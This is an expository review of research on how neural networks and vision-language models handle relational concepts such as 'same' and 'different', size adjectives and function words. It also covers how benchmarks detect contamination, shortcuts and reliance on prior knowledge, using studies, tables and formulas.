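The results are less clear for the harder task, in which "big" is relative to objects of the same shape. FiLM scores 88 percent on the ordinary test, where a threshold based on the whole scene would score about 65, and 65 percent on the hard test, where the biggest-or-smallest rule would score 50. Neither strategy alone explains its results. FiLM might be applying the correct threshold imprecisely, or using a mixture of that threshold and the biggest-or-smallest shortcut.

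The test with swapped adjectives is much more decisive. In this test, "big" appears with the shapes that "small" appeared with in training, and vice versa. The table compares the three networks' scores, in percent, with the score predicted for a network that ignores the adjective.

| Network | Familiar pairs | Swapped pairs, predicted | Swapped pairs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 60.8 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
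| Stacked attention | 78.1 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| FiLM | 84.9 | 15.1 | 15.3 |

The rule that ignores the adjective predicts all three scores to within 2 points. Random mistakes on unfamiliar phrases would have moved the scores towards 50 percent, and correct use of the adjectives would have left them unchanged.

### Small words in CLEVR

In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) looked for the strategies used by networks trained on CLEVR itself. They trained five MAC networks, each with a different seed, and the networks averaged 97.7 percent on CLEVR's validation questions. They then asked the networks new kinds of yes/no questions with familiar words, such as "Is the gray thing behind the red thing?"

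CLEVR uses "or" inclusively, so an object that is both small and metal counts as "small or metal". On images where every sphere was both, the networks at first tended to answer "yes" when asked whether any spheres were small or metal. By the end of training, three of the five answered "no" more than half the time, as if "or" meant "one but not both". Portelance and colleagues suspected that the networks had come to contrast "or" with "and". When they removed every question containing "and" from the training data, only one of five networks preferred the exclusive reading.

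This fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak. Four of the ten networks preferred the exclusive reading, and if removing "and" made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. In a further experiment that kept "and" but made "or" much rarer, all five networks preferred the inclusive reading. CLEVR itself uses "or" only in counting questions, so putting it in yes/no questions may have contributed to the errors.

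The networks were usually right about "more" and "fewer" when the two groups differed in number, but did worse than chance when the groups were equal. Portelance and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that questions about "the same number" might be interfering, but the problem remained when they removed those questions. They then found that CLEVR rarely uses "more" or "fewer" with equal groups, and only in more complex questions.

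The networks also answered questions with "behind" and "in front of" more accurately when the objects were farther apart. Portelance and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned gradual meanings for these words, even though CLEVR defines both by a sharp boundary. But a network with the sharp rule and an imprecise estimate of each object's position would make the same errors. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their questions where the gradual pattern comes from.

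Changing the training data gave better evidence of how the networks related "in front of" and "behind". The researchers cut the number of times "in front of" appeared from about 147,500 to 39,300, to match how rarely children hear it compared with "behind". Accuracy on "in front of" fell to about chance, while accuracy on "behind" hardly changed. If the networks had treated the two words as opposites governed by one rule, the many examples of "behind" should have helped with "in front of" too.

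## How did conclusions about "same" and "different" change as the tests multiplied?

FiLM correctly answered 99.1 percent of the CLEVR questions that compare attributes, such as whether two objects have the same shape. But CLEVR has only three shapes, so a network can classify each object's shape and compare the labels. That method does not work for random squiggles, which people can match at a glance without having words for them. Researchers have tested machine-learning systems on such shapes since 2011. For neural networks, nearly every change of architecture, pictures or training method has changed the conclusion about whether they can tell "same" from "different".

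### Twenty-three problems and nine networks

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011, has 23 problems. In each, the solver must find the rule that separates two classes of images. All the images show simple closed curves in black on white. In problem 1, the two shapes in an image are either identical or different. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes either lies between the other two or doesn't. People usually needed a few examples to find the rule, and about six for problem 20, which involves mirror images.

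Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on each problem, with a million training images per problem. Each network had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. Even the best of the nine did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial relations, such as "inside" or "touching". On problems 7 and 20, it was hardly better than chance.

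Earlier studies had reported similar failures, but they tested only a few architectures, so poor settings could have been the cause. Testing nine networks made that less likely. The best and worst networks differed by less than 10 points on the spatial problems, but the deeper networks did clearly better on the same-different problems, which left open whether a much deeper one would succeed.

SVRT problems are also difficult to compare because they use different pictures as well as different rules. Some have two shapes while others have three or more, so the pictures could be making some problems hard.

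### One set of images with two labels

Kim and colleagues built a generator called parametric SVRT to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the images. It places small square patterns of random black and white pixels on a blank background. Each image has a spatial label for whether the patterns are arranged more horizontally or more vertically, and a same-different label for whether at least two patterns are identical. Since both tasks use the same images, any difference in difficulty must come from the rule.

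The researchers varied the width of the patterns (3 to 7 pixels), the width of the image (30 to 180 pixels) and the number of patterns (2 to 6), one at a time. For each value, they trained ten new networks on 20 million images each. No image was repeated, so training accuracy measured performance on new images.

On the spatial task, every network began learning immediately and soon approached 100 percent accuracy. On the same-different task, some networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved suddenly, while others with identical settings never improved. When the image was wider than 60 pixels, more than half of the ten runs never learned.

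For the runs that did learn, Kim and colleagues averaged accuracy over all of training, so slow learning also lowered the score. This average fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the images got larger or the number of patterns increased. Larger patterns made no difference. Networks with more filters or more layers reached higher accuracy when they learned, but more of their runs failed.

Kim and colleagues suggested that the networks were learning "subtraction templates". Suppose a filter covers two regions and uses the same weights in both, but with opposite signs. If the regions contain patterns with pixel values $a_i$ and $b_i$, the filter's output is

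$$\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_i w_i b_i = \sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i).$$

The filter's output is zero whenever the two patterns are identical, whatever they look like. But it works only if the patterns lie exactly where its two regions are, so the network needs another filter for every other relative position.

Widening the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels increases the number of possible patterns from $2^9 = 512$ to $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, yet the networks learned just as well, so they were not memorizing individual patterns. Most runs failed when the image was widened from 60 to 180 pixels, although this increases the number of relative positions only about tenfold, from roughly $113^2$ to $353^2$ for patterns 4 pixels wide. The networks may well have been learning these relative positions one by one.

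The evidence for the templates is indirect, and Kim and colleagues called them a working hypothesis. One result does not fit this hypothesis well, because a single template should work however many patterns the image contains, but accuracy fell somewhat as the number of patterns increased.

The relation network, which compares all pairs of image locations, had similar trouble with large images and never learned at the largest size. The researchers also trained it to judge whether two coloured shapes were the same, leaving out one of the 12 combinations of colour and shape. It reached about 90 percent accuracy in training but stayed at chance on images with the missing combination.

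A "Siamese" network, which received each pattern in a separate image, learned the task at every image size. Kim and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks have trouble because they can't separate objects from one another. They suggested that feedback mechanisms such as attention, working memory and perceptual grouping may be key to abstract visual reasoning. In a shorter account of the work, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) stated more firmly that convolutional networks solve such tasks by rote memorization.

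The Siamese network's success shows that separating the objects is enough to make this task easy, but not that a network needs the objects separated, or needs feedback, to learn it.

### A deeper network succeeds

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-50, a much deeper network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. After further training on 28,000 images per problem, it reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, so these tasks do not require feedback.

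The earlier result held in part, since ResNet-50 still did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones when trained on only 1,000 images. Funke and colleagues warned against taking this as a difference between networks and people, because people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience. A human visual system that had to learn both tasks from scratch might also do worse on same-different problems.

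Their network differed from the earlier ones in both depth and pretraining, so the experiment could not show which mattered. In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers from random weights, using 500 to 120,000 images per problem. ResNet-50 learned seven of the spatial problems from 500 images, but needed 120,000 for problem 21, which asks whether one shape is a rotated and resized copy of the other. With enough examples, therefore, the network could learn even this hard problem without pretraining.

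Depth alone may not explain the success either. In *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*, Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021) tested whether the success came from residual connections, which let information bypass layers in a ResNet, and found that they had only a marginal effect.

Vaishnav and colleagues also grouped the problems by how accuracy varied with depth and the amount of training data. The main division was again between same-different and spatial problems, but three problems were grouped unexpectedly. Two of them, problems 6 and 17, which Kim and colleagues had counted as spatial, joined the same-different group because their rules involve both kinds of relation.

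Problem 15 asks whether four shapes are identical, but it ended up in the spatial group. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect a shortcut, because identical shapes form a square in these images and different ones form a trapezoid. A network could therefore solve the problem from the arrangement without comparing shapes.

By 2021, standard networks could learn to recognise sameness in SVRT images, though they usually needed more examples for this than for spatial relations. But these studies tested them only on in-distribution images.

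### The same rule with differently drawn shapes

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on SVRT problem 1 and tested them on nine new versions. The rule stayed the same, but the shapes changed, for example to polygons, thick outlines, filled figures, coloured outlines or arrows.

The performance measure is the probability that a network gives a random "same" image a higher "same" score than a random "different" image. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Unlike accuracy, this measure is not lowered when a network ranks new images correctly but has its threshold between "same" and "different" in the wrong place. The table covers networks trained only on the original images and groups the test sets by result.

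| Test images | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|
| Original curves | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Irregular, regular and open polygons | 0.8 or higher | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker outlines; scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or higher |
| Filled polygons | 0.7 or lower | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured outlines; "lines"; "arrows" | 0.7 or lower | 0.7 or lower |

In the "lines" set, each object is a bent line made from two open squares, and the two objects in a "different" pair are mirror images. In the "arrows" set, the arrowheads in a "different" pair point in opposite directions.

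The networks might have failed because the new pictures were unfamiliar. To check this, Puebla and Bowers also trained them to judge which object was further to the right, using pictures of every kind. The networks learned this almost perfectly, so they could process the new pictures well enough to locate the objects. But the training for the same-different task still used only the original curves, and the ResNets still did poorly on that task with lines and arrows.

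More varied training helped the networks recognize sameness in some new picture sets but not others. When the networks trained on all but one of the ten picture sets, the relation network scored at least 0.8 on every held-out set except lines and arrows. All the networks did poorly on lines. After training on all ten sets, the networks did poorly on three of four new sets, mostly because they gave "different" pairs high "same" scores.

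Siamese networks, which received the two objects in separate images, also did poorly on the lines and scrambled polygons after training on irregular shapes. Separating the objects had made the task easy to learn on Kim and colleagues' patterns, but it was not enough to produce a rule that carries over to new kinds of shapes. A follow-up paper, *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (Puebla and Bowers, 2023), compared ResNet-50 with five models that had added mechanisms, such as attention or an external memory. Some of the five did better on the sets that were hardest for ResNet-50, but none did well on all 14 test sets.

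In 2022, Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks could not learn the same-different relation and that some kind of symbolic machinery might be necessary. Funke agreed that the networks were not generalizing, but in a Quanta Magazine article republished by Nautilus, she advised being "very careful" about claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn the concept. The evidence supports her caution, because although Puebla and Bowers varied the pictures and tasks extensively, their 2022 networks were all conventionally trained and had been pretrained on either ImageNet photographs or sketches.

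### Four kinds of object and three starting points

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied architecture, pretraining and training pictures together. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images. Each network started from random weights, ImageNet pretraining, or CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. They then trained each network on pairs of squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects.

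Each of these four datasets had 6,400 training images, and the objects in the test images were always new. Both architectures stayed at chance on new squiggles when they started from random weights, but when they started from CLIP they were nearly perfect on new objects of the kind they had trained on. The table shows the CLIP-pretrained Transformer's scores on every kind of object, in percent. Each figure is the median of five runs, and the last column averages the three kinds of object that were not in training.

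| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Textured shapes | Photographs | Average on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 72.6 |

Anyone who tested only the network trained on textured shapes, and tested it only on squiggles, would have concluded that it had not learned the relation at all. But a network with the same architecture and pretraining transferred almost perfectly after training on squiggles.

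The medians make this success look more reliable than it was. They don't show that one of the five runs trained on squiggles did much worse on the other kinds of object.

The difference in results between the training sets probably comes from a shortcut. Two different textured shapes always differed in colour, texture and outline, so a network could tell them apart by colour or texture alone. Squiggles differ only in outline. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues made pairs with the same colour and texture but different outlines. The network trained on textured shapes classified 89 percent of these pairs as "same". When trained on plain grey versions of the shapes, it classified only 2 percent of the pairs as "same".

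In all four datasets, the two objects in a "same" pair matched pixel for pixel, so a network might have been comparing small patches. The researchers therefore rendered pairs of 3D objects on a table, with each object turned at random. The CLIP-pretrained Transformers still got 80 to 90 percent right without training on such scenes. No other combination of architecture and pretraining transferred consistently.

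They also took the network trained on squiggles and tested it on the pictures from Puebla and Bowers. It did almost perfectly on all the original nine sets except arrows and lines. It classified every pair of lines as "same", including the mirror images. This suggested that the network treated mirror images as the same object, so the researchers made new "different" pairs by matching each object with a flipped copy of itself. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.1 percent on squiggles and from 97.7 to 51.6 percent on characters, because the network classified many flipped pairs as "same".

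Pretraining may have taught the network to treat mirror images as the same, since developers often flip training photographs to get more examples. This is sensible for most photographs, because a mirrored cup is still a cup. The network's errors on lines therefore don't show that it has no concept of sameness, since its concept may be looser than the test's definition.

The network also classified nearly all pairs of slightly different rectangles as "same". Tartaglini and colleagues think it labels two objects "same" when they are similar enough, with a threshold that suits squiggles but is too lenient for rectangles. This leniency would help it with 3D objects, since two views of the same object rarely match exactly.

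At least for Transformers, these results contradict the view that standard networks cannot learn a transferable same-different relation. The case against convolutional networks is weaker than before but still partly holds. ImageNet-pretrained ResNets again transferred poorly. A ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP and then trained on characters averaged 88.9 percent on the other three kinds of object, but it did not transfer reliably to the 3D scenes.

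It is unclear why CLIP pretraining helped. CLIP used 400 million images, compared with at most 14 million for ImageNet, and its images were more varied and came with captions. Some captions may have contained phrases such as "two of". Separating these explanations would require pretraining networks that differ in only one of these respects.

### The same small networks with a different objective

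In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) changed how the small architectures of Kim and colleagues were trained. They used problem 1 of SVRT and the nine versions by Puebla and Bowers, and treated each kind of shape as a separate task. With conventional training on all ten tasks, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly stayed at chance, even on new images of familiar shapes. A few exceptions did better, such as the two-layer network, which scored 99 percent on scrambled polygons.

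Conventional training looks for one set of weights $\phi$ that makes the total error across all tasks as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conventional}} = \sum_{t} L_t(\phi),$$

where $L_t$ is the error on task $t$. Gupta and colleagues compared this with a form of meta-learning called MAML, which looks for starting weights $\theta$ that work well after a small adjustment to each task:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAML}} = \sum_{t} L_t(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta).$$

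Here $\nabla L_t(\theta)$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the adjustment is a step of size $\alpha$ the other way.

An invented example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the errors on two tasks are $(\phi-1)^2$ and $(\phi+1)^2$. The best compromise is $\phi = 0$, with a total error of 2. In MAML, 0 is also the best starting point, but one step with $\alpha = 0.25$ moves the weight to 0.5 for one task and −0.5 for the other, which reduces the total error to 0.5.

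For the shapes, each round of meta-learning worked as follows:

1. The program picked one kind of shape and drew 4 to 10 labelled practice images and 3 test images.
2. A copy of the network adjusted its weights using the practice images.
3. The program measured the copy's error on the test images.
4. It then changed the original network's weights so that a copy would do better on the test images after the same practice.

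A network therefore improves only if what it learns from one set of images helps with another. Gupta and colleagues think this favours learning the general relation over details of particular shapes. The conventionally trained networks received the same images, combined into one large training set.

After meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of all ten kinds. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them, so depth still mattered. The researchers then trained the six-layer network with one kind of shape left out at a time and tested it on the missing kind. It scored about 95 percent or higher on every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled polygons. Lines were the hardest again, but the network still did better than chance on them.

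The six-layer network represented the relation without pretraining, feedback or separated objects, which disproves the idea that small convolutional networks cannot represent it. The 2018 conclusion that such networks learn it poorly with conventional training still holds.

The comparison with Puebla and Bowers is less direct. Meta-learning trains a network to adapt to a task using a few labelled images before it is tested. If the tests on held-out shapes also included this step, the meta-trained network had seen some labelled examples of the new shapes, while the networks of Puebla and Bowers had seen none. Testing the meta-trained network without this step would show how much those examples helped.

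These networks had no pretraining that could have taught them to ignore mirroring, so pretraining doesn't explain their trouble with lines. Two random polygons usually differ in many ways, so a rough comparison is enough to tell them apart, but mirrored lines have the same length and number of corners. A network trained on other shapes may never have needed a comparison precise enough for lines.

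### Vision-language models and shapes without names

Researchers have also tested pretrained vision-language models on sameness, usually without training them further. In one part of *CIVET* (2025), models judged whether an object was smaller than, larger than or the same size as others. Most never correctly answered "same". CLIP favoured the answer "same", so it did best on "same" but very badly on "smaller" and "larger".

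Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, showed models an object made of two to six simple shapes, followed by a second image. The models had to decide whether the second image contained the same object, possibly moved, turned or resized as a whole, or whether one of its parts had shifted. On the standard version, none of the models did significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all among the leading models in mid-2025. A person who took the test got everything right.

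These three models scored 12 to 17 points higher on two other versions. In one, the object's parts did not touch. In the other, the object stayed in exactly the same place unless a part had shifted, so comparing pixels was enough. Results from the standard version alone would suggest that the models cannot compare objects at all.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected that such models compare names instead of shapes. In *VLMs Need Words*, they asked models which of four shapes matched a reference shape. The shapes were either familiar named shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles. Models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step in words. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 25.

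| Model | Named, direct | Named, with reasoning | Squiggles, direct | Squiggles, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | 54.1 | 97.3 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 93.5 | 99.4 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 99.7 | 99.9 | 57.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 72.7 | 91.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 |

Reasoning in words helped a lot with named shapes, at least where there was room for improvement. With squiggles, it made little difference or lowered scores, by 19 points for the largest Qwen model. Shahgir and colleagues found that when models had no name for a shape, they tended to produce inaccurate descriptions of it, which then led to wrong answers.

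The same pattern appeared in photographs. When models matched points on two objects of the same kind, they did better on parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, than on unnamed places, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. With reasoning, the largest Qwen model scored 65.3 percent on named points and 47.9 percent on unnamed ones.

Squiggles may also be harder to tell apart than stars and circles, which would lower accuracy even for a model that did compare shapes. To separate the two explanations, Shahgir and colleagues taught models made-up names for the unfamiliar shapes. The models then became much better at matching the same shapes, which is good evidence that names matter.

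Other models, trained directly on the matching task without learning names, did even better. The architecture can therefore learn to match unfamiliar shapes, even though its usual training had not taught it to do so reliably.

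## How can pretrained vision-language models be tested across many versions of a task?

Kuhnle knew that his networks' training data contained no red squares, because he had set the generator not to draw any. Nobody outside the company knows which images and texts a commercial vision-language model was trained on, so outside researchers can't tell whether a test item is out-of-distribution. The training data may even include the item together with its answer, a problem called contamination. Researchers also can't train a new copy of the model for every configuration, because each training run costs too much. They can still make many versions of a test item and compare the model's answers, though the results apply to the trained model rather than its architecture.

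Contamination is hard to rule out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models became significantly more accurate when the prompt named the dataset. This suggests that the models had learned the dataset's patterns, and perhaps some of its test questions, from the web. Asadi and colleagues argue that a new public benchmark offers only temporary protection, because the next generation of models will train on it.

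### New values in the same question

A memorised answer should be wrong when the numbers in the question change. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote 501 small programs for *DynaMath*, one for each maths question with a picture. Each program picks values at random, usually draws a matching figure, and computes the correct answer. Running every program ten times gave 5,010 questions, which they gave to 14 models.

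One program generates a plot of $|x-a|$ and a question about whether the function is differentiable at $x=0$. The graph has a sharp corner at $x=a$, so the answer is "no" only when $a$ is zero. GPT-4o kept placing the corner at zero and was wrong on seven of eight further versions in which the graph had shifted. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always gave the period of a wave as $2\pi$, whatever the figure showed. Such unchanging answers made up only about 4 percent of Claude's errors, so memorised answers were a small part of the problem.

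Zou and colleagues report two scores. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. With $N$ questions and $M$ versions of each, average-case and worst-case accuracy are

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} c_{ij}.$$

A question therefore counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model gets every version right.

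Suppose a model answers 70 percent of all versions correctly, with ten versions per question. If success depends only on the question, the model gets all ten versions right for 70 percent of the questions and all ten wrong for the rest. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every version, is then also 70 percent. If each version is instead an independent draw with a 70 percent chance of success, worst-case accuracy is only $0.7^{10} \approx 2.8$ percent. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but only in the first can the model reliably solve any of the questions.

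GPT-4o scored 63.7 percent on average and 34.7 percent in the worst case, which counts a question only if all ten versions are answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.8 and 35.3 percent. If all questions had been equally hard and the results on their versions independent, GPT-4o's worst-case score would have been about 1 percent, so its success depended heavily on the question. But it failed at least one version of nearly half the questions that it could answer on average. Worst-case accuracy can only fall as versions are added, so these figures are comparable only with others based on ten versions. Twenty students averaged 77.3 percent, but they answered only two versions of each question, so we don't know how often people would get all ten right.

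Random variation in a model's answers also lowers the worst-case score. When Zou and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o five times, about 6 percent of its answers differed from the first one. A model with a 94 percent chance of getting each version right would get all ten right only 54 percent of the time. If spread evenly over the questions, random variation of this size could explain most of GPT-4o's drop. It could not explain the drop for Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model that fell from 55.1 to 28.3 percent, because about 99 percent of that model's repeated answers agreed.

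On 21.8 percent of the questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but gave the same wrong answer every time on others, which is direct evidence that its failures were not all random. Repeating each version makes it possible to tell consistent failures from random ones.

A stable overall score does not show that individual answers are stable. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that when inputs are corrupted at random in three different ways, a model's accuracy on the worst of the three is at most about 2 points below its average. A model could change its answers to many items without affecting that figure if its gains and losses cancel out.

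Researchers can also keep the pictures the same and change only the question. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026), a model receives one form of question in each condition and answers it five times for each of 160 scenes, which makes 800 calls per condition. The analysis groups the five answers about each scene because they carry less information than answers about five different scenes.

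### One changed element in a picture

A program can also draw pictures that differ in a single detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) drew grids of circles or tally marks, with the number in each cell rising from one at the edges to a maximum in the centre. They altered one cell, for example by removing a circle, and asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many circles or marks it contained. The models were right 22 percent of the time, and 43 percent of the time they gave the number that would have fitted the surrounding pattern. They must have inferred that number from the picture, because the researchers had invented the grids and the models could not have learned it from the web.

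Most of the images in the study are counterfactual, meaning that they contradict common knowledge. Vo and colleagues showed the models an Adidas logo with four stripes, a puma with five legs and a chessboard with a piece missing. All five models answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the modified pictures, their accuracy averaged 17 percent across seven kinds of image, and 76 percent of their answers were wrong but matched common knowledge.

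Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *CounterCount* with newer models and closely matched pairs. Each of their 554 pairs consists of an ordinary image and an edited copy in which one count is unusual, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary images and 49.5 percent on the edited ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9 percent, but scored 47.5 percent on the edited ones, where the open model Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6 percent. The ordinary images could not reveal this difference, because a model can answer correctly either by counting the rabbit's ears or by remembering that rabbits have two.

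On edited images, the models gave the usual count 39 percent of the time and some other wrong count 11 percent of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as evidence that the models relied on prior knowledge. Ordinary miscounting could explain part of the pattern, because a model that is off by one when counting five legs will often answer "four". But the models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the images with something removed, and for 22 to 36 percent of those with something added. The models seem to overlook missing parts more easily than extra ones, and a tendency to miscount by one would not by itself produce such a large difference.

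Recognising the subject in the picture contributed to the errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited images by 4 points, as did warning the models that some images were altered. The main results came from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy by about 4 points on average, so its absence does not explain most of their failure.

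### Did the change make the item harder?

A model may do worse on a changed item because the item is harder, not because the model was relying on memory or a shortcut. An editing program might draw the fifth leg badly, or a random number might lead to awkward arithmetic. In *DynaMath*, Zou and colleagues classified 19 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors as calculation mistakes, and they think many of these arose because their programs did not choose convenient numbers, as a textbook writer would.

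One remedy is to test people on both versions. Alzahrani and colleagues found that people scored 98.9 percent on the ordinary images and 97.5 percent on the edited ones, after seeing each for only a few seconds. These figures are majority votes of 25 people, so individuals probably did somewhat worse, but a difference of 1.4 points makes it unlikely that the editing had made the parts hard to see. The objection is harder to rule out for the earlier benchmark. Vo and colleagues report that people under time pressure scored from about 45 to 96 percent on it, so some of those images were difficult for people too.

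A model can also struggle with an image that people find easy because of visual details such as thin lines. To check for this, Vo and colleagues showed every picture at three resolutions, which made little difference. They also removed the backgrounds, which raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of familiar wrong answers from 76 to 35 percent. Removing the background probably makes the remaining parts easier to find, so some of that gain may be unrelated to prior knowledge.

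Greater difficulty alone would also not explain why the models mostly chose the one wrong answer that common knowledge suggests.

### Taking the image away

Researchers can use a pretrained model as its own question-only baseline by removing the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures or videos, and did not tell the models that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, the tested models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time.

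The figure of 70 to 80 percent makes the models look less dependent on images than they are, because it is a ratio of two accuracies, uncorrected for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that got 70 percent of them right with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep $50/70$, or 71 percent, of its accuracy.

Guessing also complicates the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, which is to delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. But if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right

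$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, lost 77 percent of its items, and luck could account for a good part of that.

The deletion also made the test harder. All three models had answered the remaining questions wrongly without the image, so the wording of these questions may steer models toward a wrong answer. On what was left of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using such scores only to compare the models used to decide which questions to delete.

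A model can answer correctly without the image by using knowledge of the subject or patterns in the test. To separate the two, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until it had answered every question. Any improvement over the model's score before this training must come from patterns in the benchmark.

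On VSI-Bench, which uses templates to ask about rooms shown on video, the text-only model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects, the text-only model's score did not improve, although GPT-4o could answer 52 percent of the multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o probably relied mostly on its knowledge of the subjects.

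This finding limits what regenerated questions can show, because changing the values prevents a model from reusing memorised answers but keeps the regularities in the templates. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20 points with the video and by 19 points without it. After they removed the most predictable questions from the test, the same training gave gains of 17 and 12 points, so more of the improvement depended on the video.

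None of these experiments shows whether a model used an image it was given. A model may read the answer from the image when it has one and infer the same answer from the text when it doesn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison of the two answers as a proxy for image use, which outputs alone do not reveal.

### Separating perception from reasoning

A wrong answer can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about a picture the model read correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of error in *VRIQ*, a benchmark of 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. Each of the five puzzle types includes some puzzles with abstract shapes and others with everyday objects. The individual puzzles in the two groups are not matched, so a difference in performance between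 the groups may have several causes.

The ranking of the best three of the 21 models tested depended on the kind of picture. On abstract puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.3. The order reversed on puzzles with everyday objects, where Gemini scored 78.2 percent, Opus 76.6 and Sol 67.0. People scored 90.3 percent on the abstract puzzles and 97.7 on those with everyday objects.

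For 209 of the everyday puzzles, the researchers wrote a description of everything visible that did not give away the rule or the answer. They then asked five models to describe each puzzle and solve it in the same response. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each description agreed with the reference. If $D$ stands for a description judged correct and $A$ for a correct answer, overall accuracy splits into two parts:

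$$P(A) = P(D)\,P(A \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(A \mid \text{not } D).$$

The table gives the results in percent. The last column follows from the others by this formula.

| Model | Answers correct | Descriptions judged correct | Answers correct after a correct description | Answers correct after a wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion weights | 26.8 | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
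| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 51.7 | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

The three strongest models still missed about 9 to 12 percent of the puzzles they had described correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that an accurate description is not enough for a correct answer. When Qwen2.5-VL described a puzzle incorrectly, it usually answered incorrectly too, which suggests that it often misread the picture.

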